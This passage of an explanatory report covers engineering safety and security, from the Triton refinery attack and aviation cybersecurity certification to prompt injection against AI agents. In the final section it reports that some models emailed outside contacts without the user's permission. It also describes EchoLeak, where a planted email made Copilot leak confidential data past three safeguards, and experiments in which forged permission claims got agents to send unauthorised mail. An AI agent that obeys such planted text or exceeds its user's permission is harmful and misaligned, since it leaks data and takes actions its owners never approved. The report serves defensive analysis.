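Now suppose that the control system, the operator's screen and the safety controller are all reachable through one network. An attacker who gets into it can raise the pressure, show the operator normal readings and stop the safety controller from acting. Each layer's probability of failure is close to one, and so is the product:

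1 × 1 × 1 = 1.

The accident rate then depends on how often someone breaks in and carries this out. Even once in 1,000 years is a thousand times more frequent than the accidental failure. To keep attacks from dominating the total, the owner would have to show that they succeed less than once in a million years, and, as with the boiler, maintenance logs can't support that claim.

The Triton attackers had access to both the plant's control system and its safety controllers. FireEye, the firm that first reported the malware, found that they reached the control system first, according to Tripwire's *New Triton Attack Framework Targeting ICS Systems*. They could have shut the plant down from there, but went on to the safety controllers. Larry O'Brien of ARC Advisory Group told Control Engineering that the two systems came from different vendors. Using different vendors is a sensible precaution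 against a shared design fault, but it didn't make the two systems independent, because the attackers could reach both.

IEC (2010) includes a method for estimating how often layers of protection fail together, but it covers hardware-related failures, such as two sensors that overheat in the same cabinet. Suppose each sensor fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail one time in 10,000. If 5% of failures affect both sensors, the figure is at least 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000. Engineers can estimate the 5% from experience with similar equipment, but an attacker can choose to disable both sensors every time.

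Separation preserves some of the original protection. If the attacker controls the first two layers but can't reach the safety controller, the probability that all three layers fail is 1 × 1 × 0.001, or one in 1,000. This is a hundred times the original estimate but far below certainty. The estimate holds only if the attacker can't create a situation that the safety controller wasn't designed to handle.

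Jeffries and colleagues recommend adding layers that don't depend on computers, such as pressure relief valves, walls that contain spills, and safety logic built from relays. A relief valve that fails one time in 100 would reduce the rate of accidents caused by attacks by a factor of 100, even if the attacker controlled every computer in the plant. It would protect only against excess pressure, though, so the owner has to find another such layer for a gas leak.

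### What the standards expect of the two teams

IEC 61511 applies the ideas of IEC 61508 to the process industries, which include refineries and chemical plants. Since its 2016 edition, it has required a security risk assessment of the safety instrumented system that describes the equipment, the threats, the possible consequences and the measures that reduce the risk. The system's design must be resilient to the risks identified. IEC 61511 also requires engineers to check that shared failures between protection layers are sufficiently unlikely. The arithmetic above is a reason to do these two tasks together, since a network diagram from the security team may show that two supposedly independent layers share a route.

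IEC TR 63069, published in 2019, covers how the two teams should work together. It is a technical report, so it gives guidance and doesn't impose requirements. It has three main principles:

1. Security measures should protect the safety system from threats.
2. Safety measures should not weaken security.
3. Safety and security measures should be compatible, so that neither undermines the other.

Each team does its own risk assessment, and the two resolve conflicts together, much as in Johnson's framework. The safety team may assume that effective security measures surround its equipment. TR 63069 calls this protected area the security environment, and the security team has to create and maintain it.

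This saves the safety team from analysing every attack, but it puts a large assumption at the top of the safety argument. At the Saudi plant, the assumption would have been that only authorised engineers could change the safety controllers' programs. It was false whenever the controllers' keys were in the programming position, and the plant's own alerts showed this daily.

The FBI recommends an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a key is in the programming position. The plant had something similar, so an alarm alone isn't enough. Someone also has to be responsible for the assumption and know which safety claim depends on it. For example, the plant could require a supervisor to approve any key left there for more than an hour, and treat the controller's protection against attack as missing until someone turns the key back.

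### Patching a controller that has safety approval

Control Global reported in January 2018 that the malware did not use any vulnerability in Schneider Electric's equipment, but in June 2018 the company released a version that fixed a vulnerability. In March 2022, the FBI warned that plants were still using older, vulnerable versions.

There are good reasons for the delay. As with the insulin pump, engineers have to recheck the safety functions when they change the software. In a plant, this often means stopping the process, and large plants may go years between planned shutdowns. The affected model was also old. It went on sale in 2001, and the plant installed it in 2007. Gary Freburger, who ran the company's process automation business, acknowledged that continual security work conflicts with the usual advice to leave a working system alone.

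Zones offer a partial solution because engineers can change the protection around a controller more often than the controller itself. The FBI's recommendations include keeping safety systems on isolated networks, using one-way gateways to send data out, locking the cabinets and auditing the keys. A plant can do most of this without changing the safety program, so it can reduce risk before the next shutdown. The safety team still has to check each measure, since a new gateway could delay an alarm.

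Like the temporary restriction on the insulin pump, these measures need an end date. Without one, operators could use a plant's isolated network as a reason never to install the fix, even though the next maintenance project might add a connection to it.

### The next edition of IEC 61508

itemis' *IEC 61508 (Basic Standard for Functional Safety)* lists the second edition, from 2010, as the current one. In that edition, engineers who find that a deliberate attack is reasonably foreseeable *should* analyse the security threats, and the standard refers them to IEC 62443 for guidance. The word "should" makes this a recommendation.

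IEC's committees have been working on a third edition of IEC 61508. Its wording on security could change until publication, so a safety case shouldn't rely on a draft. The most important thing to check in the published text will be whether it makes the threat analysis mandatory. Until then, a refinery that wants its suppliers to meet a firm requirement can cite IEC 61511, but that standard doesn't cover factory robots or lifts.

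## How aircraft certification ties attacks to the severity of failures

Aviation regulators already had a scale for how badly a failure could harm an aeroplane, so they also use it to rate the effects of attacks. A refinery, by contrast, grades its safety functions and its protection against attackers on separate scales, and a grade on one can't be converted to a grade on the other.

### Failure conditions

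A failure condition is a state of the aircraft that results from failures, and engineers class it by the severity of its effects. For large aeroplanes, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets a probability limit for each class in its guidance on a rule called CS-25.1309:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level and objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
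| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 (for reference only) | D: 26 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C: 62 |
| Hazardous | An overloaded crew, or a few deaths or serious injuries | 1 in 10 million | B: 69 |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | 1 in a billion | A: 71 |

A fifth class, "no safety effect", has no limit. The last column shows how many objectives the software standard DO-178C sets at each level, as summarised in Torens's *Safety versus Security in Aviation, Comparing DO-178C with Security Standards*. At level A, someone other than the developer has to check 30 of the 71 objectives.

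The one-in-a-billion limit comes from accident records. Older airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe causes, and system failures explained roughly a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and they assumed that an aeroplane has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions. Each one could therefore have a probability of

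0.000001 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 0.000000001 per flight hour.

The rule also forbids any design in which a single failure causes a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

### Threat conditions

RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe wrote the security standards together and publish them under separate numbers. DO-326A (ED-202A in Europe) sets out the airworthiness security process, and DO-356A (ED-203A) supplies the methods.

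An assessment starts with its scope. The standards cover "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction", which includes malware but excludes jamming and physical attacks such as cutting wires. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) leaves physical sabotage to other agencies. Its *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) covers only attacks that could affect safety, so a device that processes passengers' credit cards is outside the scope unless an attacker could use it to reach something that matters for flight. The 2013 device case, by contrast, included confidentiality. The Italian Ministero della Defesa's *Cyber Security for Air Systems* (2020), a directive for military aircraft, has a wider scope that includes deliberate electromagnetic interference.

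As in the 2013 device case, the manufacturer also has to state what it assumes others will do, for example that airlines will lock up the laptops their mechanics use to load software.

The next step is to identify threat conditions. The Italian directive describes a threat condition as similar to a failure condition, but caused by a cyber threat. EASA's *Impact of Security Measures on Safety*, a study by outside contractors, likewise concludes that attacks and accidents lead to a "failure condition" that differs only in whether somebody intended it. For example, a wrong airspeed reading is equally dangerous whether it comes from ice on a sensor or a network intruder.

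The security team can therefore take many of its severity ratings from the safety team's list, but it may need to add to it. For example, the safety team may never have analysed wrong readings on both pilots' displays together with a silent warning system, because the three failures were too unlikely to happen together by chance. An attacker could cause all three at once, so the teams would have to rate the severity of the combination.

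Finally, the team writes threat scenarios, which describe how an attacker could bring about each threat condition. According to Torens, engineers do this first for the whole aircraft and then for each system, while the design can still change. Later they repeat the assessment at both levels to check the finished design. Blecken, Hintze and God, in *Enabling Airworthiness Security by a Holistic Security Engineering Process*, warn that in the approaches they reviewed, the results of these assessments don't reach the people who write the software. A programmer may therefore never see the scenario that a particular check is supposed to stop.

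### Level of threat and the acceptability matrix

EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) describes risk as a combination of severity and "the potentiality to attack (or, inversely, the difficulty of attacking)". The assessment team estimates the level of threat for each scenario, taking existing protections into account. If the risk is unacceptable, the team adds protection, checks how well it works and repeats the assessment until every remaining risk is acceptable.

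An acceptability matrix shows which combinations pass. DO-356A is a paid document, and EASA's free guidance has no matrix, so this invented one only illustrates the principle:

| Level of threat | Minor | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | acceptable | unacceptable | unacceptable | unacceptable |
| Moderate | acceptable | acceptable | unacceptable | unacceptable |
| Low | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | unacceptable |
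| Very low | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |

The more severe an attack's effect would be, the harder the attack must be to carry out for the risk to be acceptable. The threshold also depends on the type of aircraft. For example, EASA says that a threat condition with a major effect may be unacceptable on a large aeroplane but acceptable on a large helicopter.

### Security assurance levels

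The team also decides how rigorously to build and check each protection. DO-356A has four security assurance levels (SALs) for this, from 0 to 3. Torens matches SAL 0 to failures with no safety effect, SAL 1 to minor ones, SAL 2 to major ones, and SAL 3 to both hazardous and catastrophic ones.

Catastrophic conditions require two security measures, one at SAL 3 and one at SAL 2, that are independent, diverse and isolated from each other. This resembles the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

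Like the assurance levels for cars, a SAL describes the work put into a protection, not how long it would withstand an attack. A signature check built to SAL 3 is useless against someone who has stolen the signing key. Some of the work is the same as for any careful software project, so a manufacturer that already follows DO-178C can reuse part of it. The rest is specific to security, and DO-178C gives no guidance on it. Torens counts 93 objectives across DO-326A and DO-356A, against 71 in DO-178C. The security objectives cover the whole aircraft rather than just its software, so the totals don't show that security takes more work than software safety.

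### Two ways to corrupt a descent

An aeroplane's navigation database holds routes, waypoints and the heights for each approach, and airlines reload it every 28 days. Suppose an attacker lowers one height on an approach. The autopilot follows the altered path towards high ground, and the displays show the same path because they use the same file. Suppose also that the safety team classes an undetected descent below the safe path as hazardous.

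In one attack path, the attacker infects a mechanic's laptop and changes the file just before the mechanic loads it. The team rates the level of threat as high if there is no protection against this attack.

In another attack path, a passenger breaks into the entertainment system through a USB port. If he can only stop the films, there is no safety effect and the risk is acceptable, even though the attack is easy. But if the entertainment system shares a network with the server that stores the navigation database until the next update, he could alter the same file. This is harder than infecting a laptop, so the team rates the threat level as moderate.

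The team then adds two defences. The database supplier signs each file, and the aircraft rejects any file that somebody has changed since. A gateway also blocks all traffic from the cabin to the server. (Such a gateway can run on a separation kernel, a small operating system that keeps programs in isolated compartments.)

| Attack path | Severity | Threat before | Result before | Threat after | Result after |
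|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop to database | Hazardous | High | Unacceptable | Low | Acceptable |
| Entertainment system to database | Hazardous | Moderate | Unacceptable | Very low | Acceptable |
| Entertainment system only | No safety effect | High | Acceptable | High | Acceptable |

Neither defence changes the severity column. If an altered file got through anyway, the aeroplane would descend just as far below the safe path. The passenger's seat doesn't make the result milder either, so a team that rated every attack from the cabin as minor would be making a mistake. (The owner of the purchasing agent could class its actions by effect in the same way.)

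The signature does not protect against a third path, in which an employee of the database supplier alters the height before the supplier signs the file. The team has to rate that path separately and might require a second person to compare the heights with the official charts.

A condition's severity changes only if its effect does. A terrain warning that uses separate data might alert the crew in time, and the safety team could then class the condition as major. But the security team would have to show that the attacker can't also alter the terrain data. Curtiss-Wright's *RTCA DO-326A* lists both terrain warning and navigation databases among the things the standard covers.

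If the safety team had classed the descent as catastrophic, the laptop path would still be unacceptable after these changes, because a low level of threat is not low enough for a catastrophic failure. The aircraft would also need a second independent measure. Another check using the same signing key wouldn't qualify, since an attacker who stole the key could defeat both.

### Why the assessment gives no attack rate

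EASA asks for a level of threat, not a probability of attack per flight hour. The one-in-a-billion limit started from a long record of accidents, and there is no comparable record of attacks on airliners. For a new design, engineers can also multiply the failure rates of independent parts, but an attacker may be able to disable those parts together, as with the boiler's two cut-outs.

Flight hours are also a poor unit for attacks. An attacker who alters one database file before an airline distributes it might get the altered file onto 200 aeroplanes in one night, however many hours they have flown.

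Aviation had already dealt with a similar problem in software, where DO-178C sets the developer's objectives by severity and doesn't require a failure rate.

The drawback of giving no number is that a regulator can't add a "low" level of threat to a one-in-a-billion failure rate, so she can't tell whether attacks or failures contribute more to the risk of a particular catastrophe. The refinery arithmetic suggests that attacks could easily contribute more.

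The matrix also covers only one scenario at a time. If a design has a dozen attack paths to the same hazardous condition, and each has a low level of threat, all twelve pass. A dozen component faults that could cause the same condition would have to share a single limit of one in 10 million. If the same attacker could try every path, the harder ones add little, because the attacker will normally choose the easiest. But a passenger and a dishonest employee of the database supplier don't have the same paths available.

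Even without the number, certification still involves judging likelihood. The FAA expects applicants to analyse how likely somebody is to exploit a vulnerability, and the Italian directive has a table of "probability levels" for threat conditions. The rating depends on which attacker the team has in mind, as it did for the car chip whose score ranged from 11 to 27.

Still, an invented probability would be worse, because it would look as reliable as a measured failure rate. The British railway team also listed the capability each attack needed and left probabilities to government agencies. The difficulty of an attack can at least be tested, and EASA asks for testing "from the perspective of a potential adversary" when necessary. It also expects manufacturers to assess new threats after an aircraft enters service. A team could reduce the problem of multiple paths by listing together all the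 paths to each condition and requiring a lower level of threat when there are many.

### From special conditions to general rules

Before 2007, guidance on aircraft safety didn't specifically address network security. In June of that year, RTCA set up a committee on the subject after Boeing asked for help in meeting new security requirements, according to RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 216* (2026).

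Those requirements were special conditions, which are rules that the FAA writes for one design when its general rules don't cover a new feature. The FAA has issued them for security in every new project for a large airliner since the Boeing 787. Manufacturers generally have to do three things:

1. Isolate or protect the aircraft's systems from unauthorised access.
2. Prevent malicious or accidental changes to the systems needed for safe flight.
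3. Provide procedures that keep these protections working in service.

From 2013 to 2022, the FAA issued 68 special conditions for cybersecurity. It estimates that each one cost the agency $13,498, or about $92,000 a year in total, so a general rule would save it little money. The FAA had no figures for manufacturers' costs. The better argument for a general rule is that requirements written project by project can differ from one another and from those of other countries.

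An advisory group of industry and government experts proposed wording for a general rule in 2016. EASA adopted it in July 2020 as CS-25.1319, which requires manufacturers of large aeroplanes to identify, assess and mitigate security risks. EASA made similar changes for small aeroplanes, helicopters, engines and propellers. It left drones for later and omitted light sport aircraft because it considered the risk low (EASA's *CRD to NPA 2019-01*).

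AMC 20-42 is EASA's guidance on meeting these rules, and it accepts the RTCA and EUROCAE standards as one way to do so. A manufacturer may use another method if EASA agrees. The guidance also applies after certification. Airlines should report security incidents to the manufacturer, and the manufacturer should tell airlines and the regulator if a new threat creates an unacceptable risk.

The FAA proposed its own general rule in August 2024, with comments due by 21 October. The rule would cover large airliners and their engines and propellers, and it largely repeats the special conditions. The FAA left out small aeroplanes and helicopters because it considers its existing rules sufficient for them.

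Makers of small aeroplanes can use a shorter method, F3532, from the standards body ASTM, which covers identifying threats, choosing security measures, assessing risk and documenting the results (*Standard Practice for Protection of Aircraft Systems from Intentional Unauthorized Electronic Interactions*). ASTM approved it in 2022 and revised it in November 2023. Manufacturers have to ask whether their regulator will accept the method.

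The FAA rule still appeared to be a proposal in summer 2026. On 1 June, the FAA published special conditions for a Honeywell modification to the Boeing 757-200 that may let outside networks reach the aircraft's systems. It did so because current standards don't adequately address such connections (Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026)). Comments were open until 16 July (Federal Register's *Special Conditions* (2026)). The special conditions don't prove that the rule was still pending, because the FAA expects to need them occasionally even after the rule takes effect.

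Regulators can also act on aircraft already in service. In January 2025, Canada's aviation authority ordered owners of certain Bombardier business jets to fit locks on network ports, and the FAA followed in July. Both regulators treated the missing locks as an unsafe condition in themselves. The FAA extended its order to all affected owners in February 2026, with a deadline of 4 September. National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026) reports that the FAA estimates 1,313 aircraft are affected in the US, at a cost of $887 each.

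Older aircraft are harder to deal with because many never had security special conditions. An FAA committee that started work in May 2025 is considering whether these aircraft need new rules (FAA, *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity Aviation Rulemaking Committee*, 2025).

### Which edition applies

DO-326B is the successor to DO-326A. EUROCAE announced the European version, ED-202B, on 17 October 2024 (EUROCAE's *New Publication* (2024)). RTCA sells both editions (RTCA's *Security*), and its committee now works with DO-326B.

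RTCA doesn't expect to publish the updated methods, DO-356B, until March 2029, so manufacturers have to use the new process with the 2018 methods. In July 2026, EUROCAE published ER-042, which answers common questions about using the two together.

EASA still recognises the older edition, ED-202A, in AMC 20-42 (Papageorgiou, 2026, *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published*). A manufacturer that wants to use ED-202B for a European certificate should therefore get EASA's agreement before starting the assessment.

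## An avionics gateway and an email-reading agent: separating instructions from data

A gateway that blocks all traffic from the cabin, as in the navigation-database example, is simpler than one that has to pass some messages and stop the rest. *Investigation into a Layered Approach to Architecting Security-Informed Safety Cases* (Netkachova, Müller and colleagues, 2015) analyses an aircraft gateway of the second kind and outlines an argument that it works. An AI agent that reads email needs a similar boundary between what strangers write and what the agent does.

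### The gateway and its three layers

The aircraft's applications belong to two security domains, A and B, which handle data of different sensitivity. An application in one domain can reach the other only through the gateway. The gateway handles two common protocols, TFTP (a very simple way to transfer files) and HTTP (which web browsers use). On an aircraft, the gateway's main purpose is to keep the safety-related applications correct and running, and secrecy matters less.

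The gateway runs on PikeOS, a commercial separation kernel. Each part of the gateway has its own compartment, called a partition. A receiver inspects each incoming message and passes it to the TFTP filter or the HTTP filter, which applies the rules for that protocol. Another partition keeps the log. Messages can travel between partitions only along channels listed in a configuration file written by the system integrator, the engineer who assembles the software.

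The safety case has three layers. The top layer, L0, sets the policy, and one of its requirements is that all communication between domains of different security levels follows a system-wide policy. L1 covers the architecture. There the requirement leads to a more specific claim, that all communication between the domains goes through the gateway. L2 covers the implementation and lists ten claims about the actual software. In an earlier paper, Netkachova, Müller and colleagues (2015), in *Security-Informed Safety Case Approach to Analysing MILS Systems*, sorted most of the ten by who or what they depend on:

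| Depends on | Examples of claims |
|---|---|
| The kernel | Partitions can communicate only through the kernel's channels, and the kernel enforces the configuration file |
| The gateway software | It runs inside partitions and can send and receive on its assigned channels |
| The integrator | The configuration file contains no mistake that lets two domains bypass the gateway |
| Development and deployment | Nobody altered the programs while building them or afterwards |

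In the L1 analysis, the team also looked for ways to defeat the design by applying guide words from a standard safety method to a function such as "connect to the gateway". They used "other than" to identify an application that poses as the gateway, and "more" to identify one that floods the gateway with messages.

The researchers say they would need a more formal model to show that the claims are complete and together imply the top-level claim, and they left this for future work. The ten claims cover routing, start-up and tampering, but none covers whether the filters recognise a bad message. The list isn't meant to be exhaustive, and a full case would have to add a claim that the filters do this.

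### What makes the boundary checkable

A TFTP filter is a good candidate for such a claim because the protocol has a fixed format. Every message starts with a two-byte number that gives its type. The basic protocol has five types: a request to read a file, a request to write one, a block of data, an acknowledgement and an error. A tester can send all 65,536 possible values and confirm that the filter rejects all but five.

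The rest of a data message is content, and the receiving software never looks for commands there. If a file contains the sentence "write a new file", the software treats that sentence as data.

The parser, the code that splits a message into its fields, can be short enough for a reviewer to read every line. The policy can also be a short list, for example that domain B may read three named files and write none. HTTP is harder because its messages are longer and have many optional parts, but a team can accept only a narrow form of HTTP request.

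Two widely used protocols show the limits of this kind of separation. In Modbus, which connects industrial controllers, each message has a function code that keeps a command to change a setting separate from the new value. On a car's CAN bus, receivers use a message's identifier to interpret the numbers in it. But neither protocol, in its basic form, authenticates the sender. A CAN message includes a checksum to catch errors from electrical noise, but an attacker can calculate a correct checksum for a false message.

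The simulated lane-keeping attack exploited this. The attacker sent correctly formatted messages containing false distances, without needing to turn data into a command. The gateway team likewise listed the threat of an application in domain B posing as one in domain A. A digital signature can prevent that but can't show that the sender is telling the truth. A safety case therefore needs separate claims that data can't become a command, that the sender is genuine, and that the content is correct.

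### One sequence of tokens

The purchasing agent lacks even the separation that Modbus has. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The agent's software stores the conversation as a list of messages, each labelled as coming from the developer, the user, the model or a tool. At every step, the software turns this list into a single string and feeds it to the model (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*).

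For the purchasing agent, that string contains the company's standing instructions, the buyer's request, the supplier's email and the labels, which appear as special markers. Training teaches the model to take account of the labels, but no code prevents a sentence in the email from influencing which tool the model calls next. The TFTP filter identifies a command from two bytes, whereas the model may take into account every word it has read.

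In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which warns against comparing the two flaws. In SQL injection, the older flaw, an attacker types part of a database command into a form, such as a search box, and the database runs it. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the user's text separately, so the database can't treat the text as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because inside the model there is only ever the "next token".

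David C, a technical director at the NCSC, prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C doubts that anyone can completely fix this weakness in a language model. He advises companies to limit the damage with safeguards outside the model, and not to use one at all if they can't tolerate the remaining risk. His reasoning applies to current models, and he presents his conclusion as very likely, not proven.

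### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and their company's files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could use it to steal data by sending an employee one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call it the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a production AI system.

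For the attack to work, the email had to arrive and the employee had to ask Copilot an ordinary work question later. Copilot could then read the outsider's email together with the company's confidential documents while preparing its answer. The planted text caused it to put confidential information into the answer in a form that made the employee's own software send that information out, without the employee clicking on anything.

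Copilot had a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a rule limiting which sites the display could contact. The researchers got past all three safeguards. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and it became public on 11 June. Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers, so EchoLeak is good evidence that such an attack was possible but weak evidence of how often attackers try one.

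*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The vulnerability catalogues also put it in the family that David C warns about. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, classifies it as command injection in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), and Microsoft's own record, in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, uses the broader category "injection". Someone who sees only the category might expect a standard fix like the parameterised query.

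In the gateway's terms, the L1 claim was false. Copilot couldn't send email by itself, but displaying an answer could send data out of the company through a request to an outside server, and the safeguards on that route were incomplete. The same problem appeared in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. In that attack, named Shadowleak by researchers, the request left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's company might have found no trace of it in its own logs. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

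Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside content from trusted content, for example by tagging external text and telling the model not to obey anything between the tags. The tags are just more tokens for the model to read, though Reddy and Gujral describe this as a hard separation. They also mention reports that Microsoft added options to stop Copilot from using outside email in certain contexts. This boundary is firmer because text that never reaches the model can't influence it, but Copilot then can't answer questions about that email.

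### Training a model to tell them apart

Before EchoLeak, researchers had tried to build models that separate instructions from data. In 2023 and 2024 they worded prompts more carefully, marked external text and trained models to ignore instructions inside it. Microsoft found that marking the text made attacks harder. This research continues, but Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues concluded in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) that such measures give some protection but no guarantee.

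Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested newer defences. They had a language model write 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. In one version, the sender claimed that the recipient's email assistant already had permission to act, for example under a company policy. In the other, the sender said that an automated reply would be fine. None contained phrases such as "ignore previous instructions".

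Two classifiers from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, couldn't distinguish the versions. On a scale where 1 is perfect sorting and 0.5 is guessing, they scored 0.43 and 0.59. The test is hard for them because they detect typical injection phrases and were given only the email, not the user's request. But an attacker would also avoid the typical phrases.

The researchers then gave the emails to an agent whose user had asked only for a summary, so it should never have sent a reply. They compared Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with SecAlign, a version trained to resist prompt injection:

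| Test | Llama 3.3 | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a reply when the email claimed permission | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Sent a reply to the neutral version | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Sent an email in response to ordinary injections | 0% | 0% |
| Reported ordinary injections when asked to | 89.8% | 54.6% |

The training seems to have made the model worse at following the limits its user had set. The researchers suggest this may be because their system prompt allowed the agent to send mail when appropriate, while SecAlign's training may have assumed a simpler situation in which the model should never act on outside text. The ordinary injections can't show a benefit from the training, because the model resisted all of them without it. Both results come from one older model, so they are weak evidence about training in general.

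Newer models also sometimes exceeded their permission, even without an attacker. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email contained one request that the user had authorised, such as creating a ticket, and one that the user hadn't, such as confirming a deal with an outside contact. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outside contact in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that external messages needed approval, the figures fell to 12%, 0% and 0%. A company should therefore give this instruction, but it still relies on the model to follow it, whereas the gateway's filter checks each message separately and can't extend permission from one to the next.

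### The argument that agents may always fall

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think the usual account of prompt injection, as instructions hidden in data, is too narrow. In their example, an email asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. That claim might be a lie, but it isn't a hidden instruction. If the agent ignores everything outsiders write, it will also ignore genuine approvals.

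The researchers build on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. It holds that whether passing on information is appropriate depends on the sender, the receiver, the person the information concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which people share it. The researchers apply the same test to an agent's actions. An attacker succeeds by falsifying one of these factors, for example by forging a message in which the user grants permission. An automated attacker that could rewrite its emails after each failure got the agent to send mail in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with under 1% for the original emails.

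The theorem is short. Suppose the purchasing agent receives an email saying that the finance department has approved a larger order. In one possible world the approval is real and the agent should place the order. In another an attacker wrote the email and the agent shouldn't. Everything the agent can see, including its history and the results of any checks, is identical in both worlds. It must therefore place the order with the same probability, *p*, in both. It makes a mistake in the attack world with probability *p* and in the genuine world with probability 1 − *p*, and

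*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1.

If the agent places such orders 20% of the time, it carries out 20% of these attacks and blocks 80% of these genuine approvals. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so at least one must be 50% or more.

The proof assumes that some claims remain unverified when the agent decides, that the attacker can produce the same claims without contradicting anything the agent has verified, and that someone has already settled which actions are appropriate. As the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't show that such a pair of worlds exists in every deployment. It also doesn't establish how common such pairs are, so an agent might encounter one a year or fifty a day.

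Nothing in the proof is specific to language models. A human clerk who got the same email and couldn't check it would face the same trade-off, and companies deal with that by giving the clerk a way to check. If the purchasing agent can look up approvals in the finance department's own system, it can tell the two worlds apart and the theorem no longer applies. The researchers accept this, but argue that the attacker can invent new kinds of claims while each check covers only some of them. That is plausible for an assistant with a broad job but less convincing for an agent that only buys office supplies, because its owner can list the few facts that should change an order and require a check for each.

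The theorem also limits what data–control separation can achieve. A perfect separator would stop the agent from treating text in the email as commands, but it couldn't determine whether finance had approved the order.

### Moving the boundary outside the model

If the model can't keep instructions and data apart, ordinary software around it can limit what the data influences. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs:

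| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if the text is only in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted text | Change the contents of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
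| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while another reads the text but has no tools | Corrupt the value that the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, and ordinary software runs it on the untrusted data | Change the contents of a planned message |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the action chosen before the removal |

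CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, is the best-known example of "code, then execute". Suppose the buyer asks the purchasing agent to order 200 chairs from the cheapest of three suppliers. The model in such a design would first write a program that opens the three emails, has a model without tools extract a price from each, compares the prices and places the order. A hidden instruction in one email to forward the competing quotations would have no effect, because the program has no forwarding step and accepts only a number from the model that reads the emails.

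A field that can hold only a number works much like the gateway's fixed message format and has the same limit. If the program also copied a bank account number from the email, an attacker could supply her own in the correct format, just as the lane-keeping attacker supplied a false distance.

These designs work best when the user's request determines the steps. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data contains, as with "Forward Monday's quotation to the finance manager." A planner that never looks at the data can't do "Do whatever is on today's to-do list," because the steps depend on what the list says.

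Their own system, FIDES, developed at Microsoft, tries to handle more of these tasks. It attaches labels to all data, recording whether it comes from a trusted source and who may read it. When the agent combines data, the labels combine as well. Suppose supplier A's quotation may be read by the buyer and A, and supplier B's by the buyer and B. A summary of both may be read only by people on both lists:

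{buyer, A} ∩ {buyer, B} = {buyer}.

If the agent then tries to send the summary to supplier A, ordinary software compares the label with the recipient and blocks the email, whatever the model has read. To avoid blocking too much, FIDES stores untrusted text in variables that the planning model can't see, and uses a model without tools to extract specific facts in a fixed format.

### What the designs cost

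Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces, such as a bank and an office, with ordinary tasks and planted attacks. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark. Without the policy checks, it let some practical attacks through, so the protection comes from the checks rather than from how it handles text.

With the checks on, FIDES completed on average 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1. With the checks off, its extra machinery reduced task completion by 6.3% compared with the basic agent. Both models are now old, and newer ones might cope better with the restrictions.

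*Bounded Agents* (2026) compares two other systems that check tool calls outside the model, APC and Progent. Neither let any attack succeed in the comparison. While under attack, they completed similar shares of the tasks:

| System | Banking tasks completed | Office tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | 59.7% | 88.5% |
| APC, with simulated human approval | 58.8% | 86.7% |

The paper also contains a tougher test, in which the researchers inserted the malicious tool call directly, as if a planted email had already fooled the model. This suits a safety case well because the result depends mainly on the software outside the model, so the owner could keep much of the evidence when the company replaces the model.

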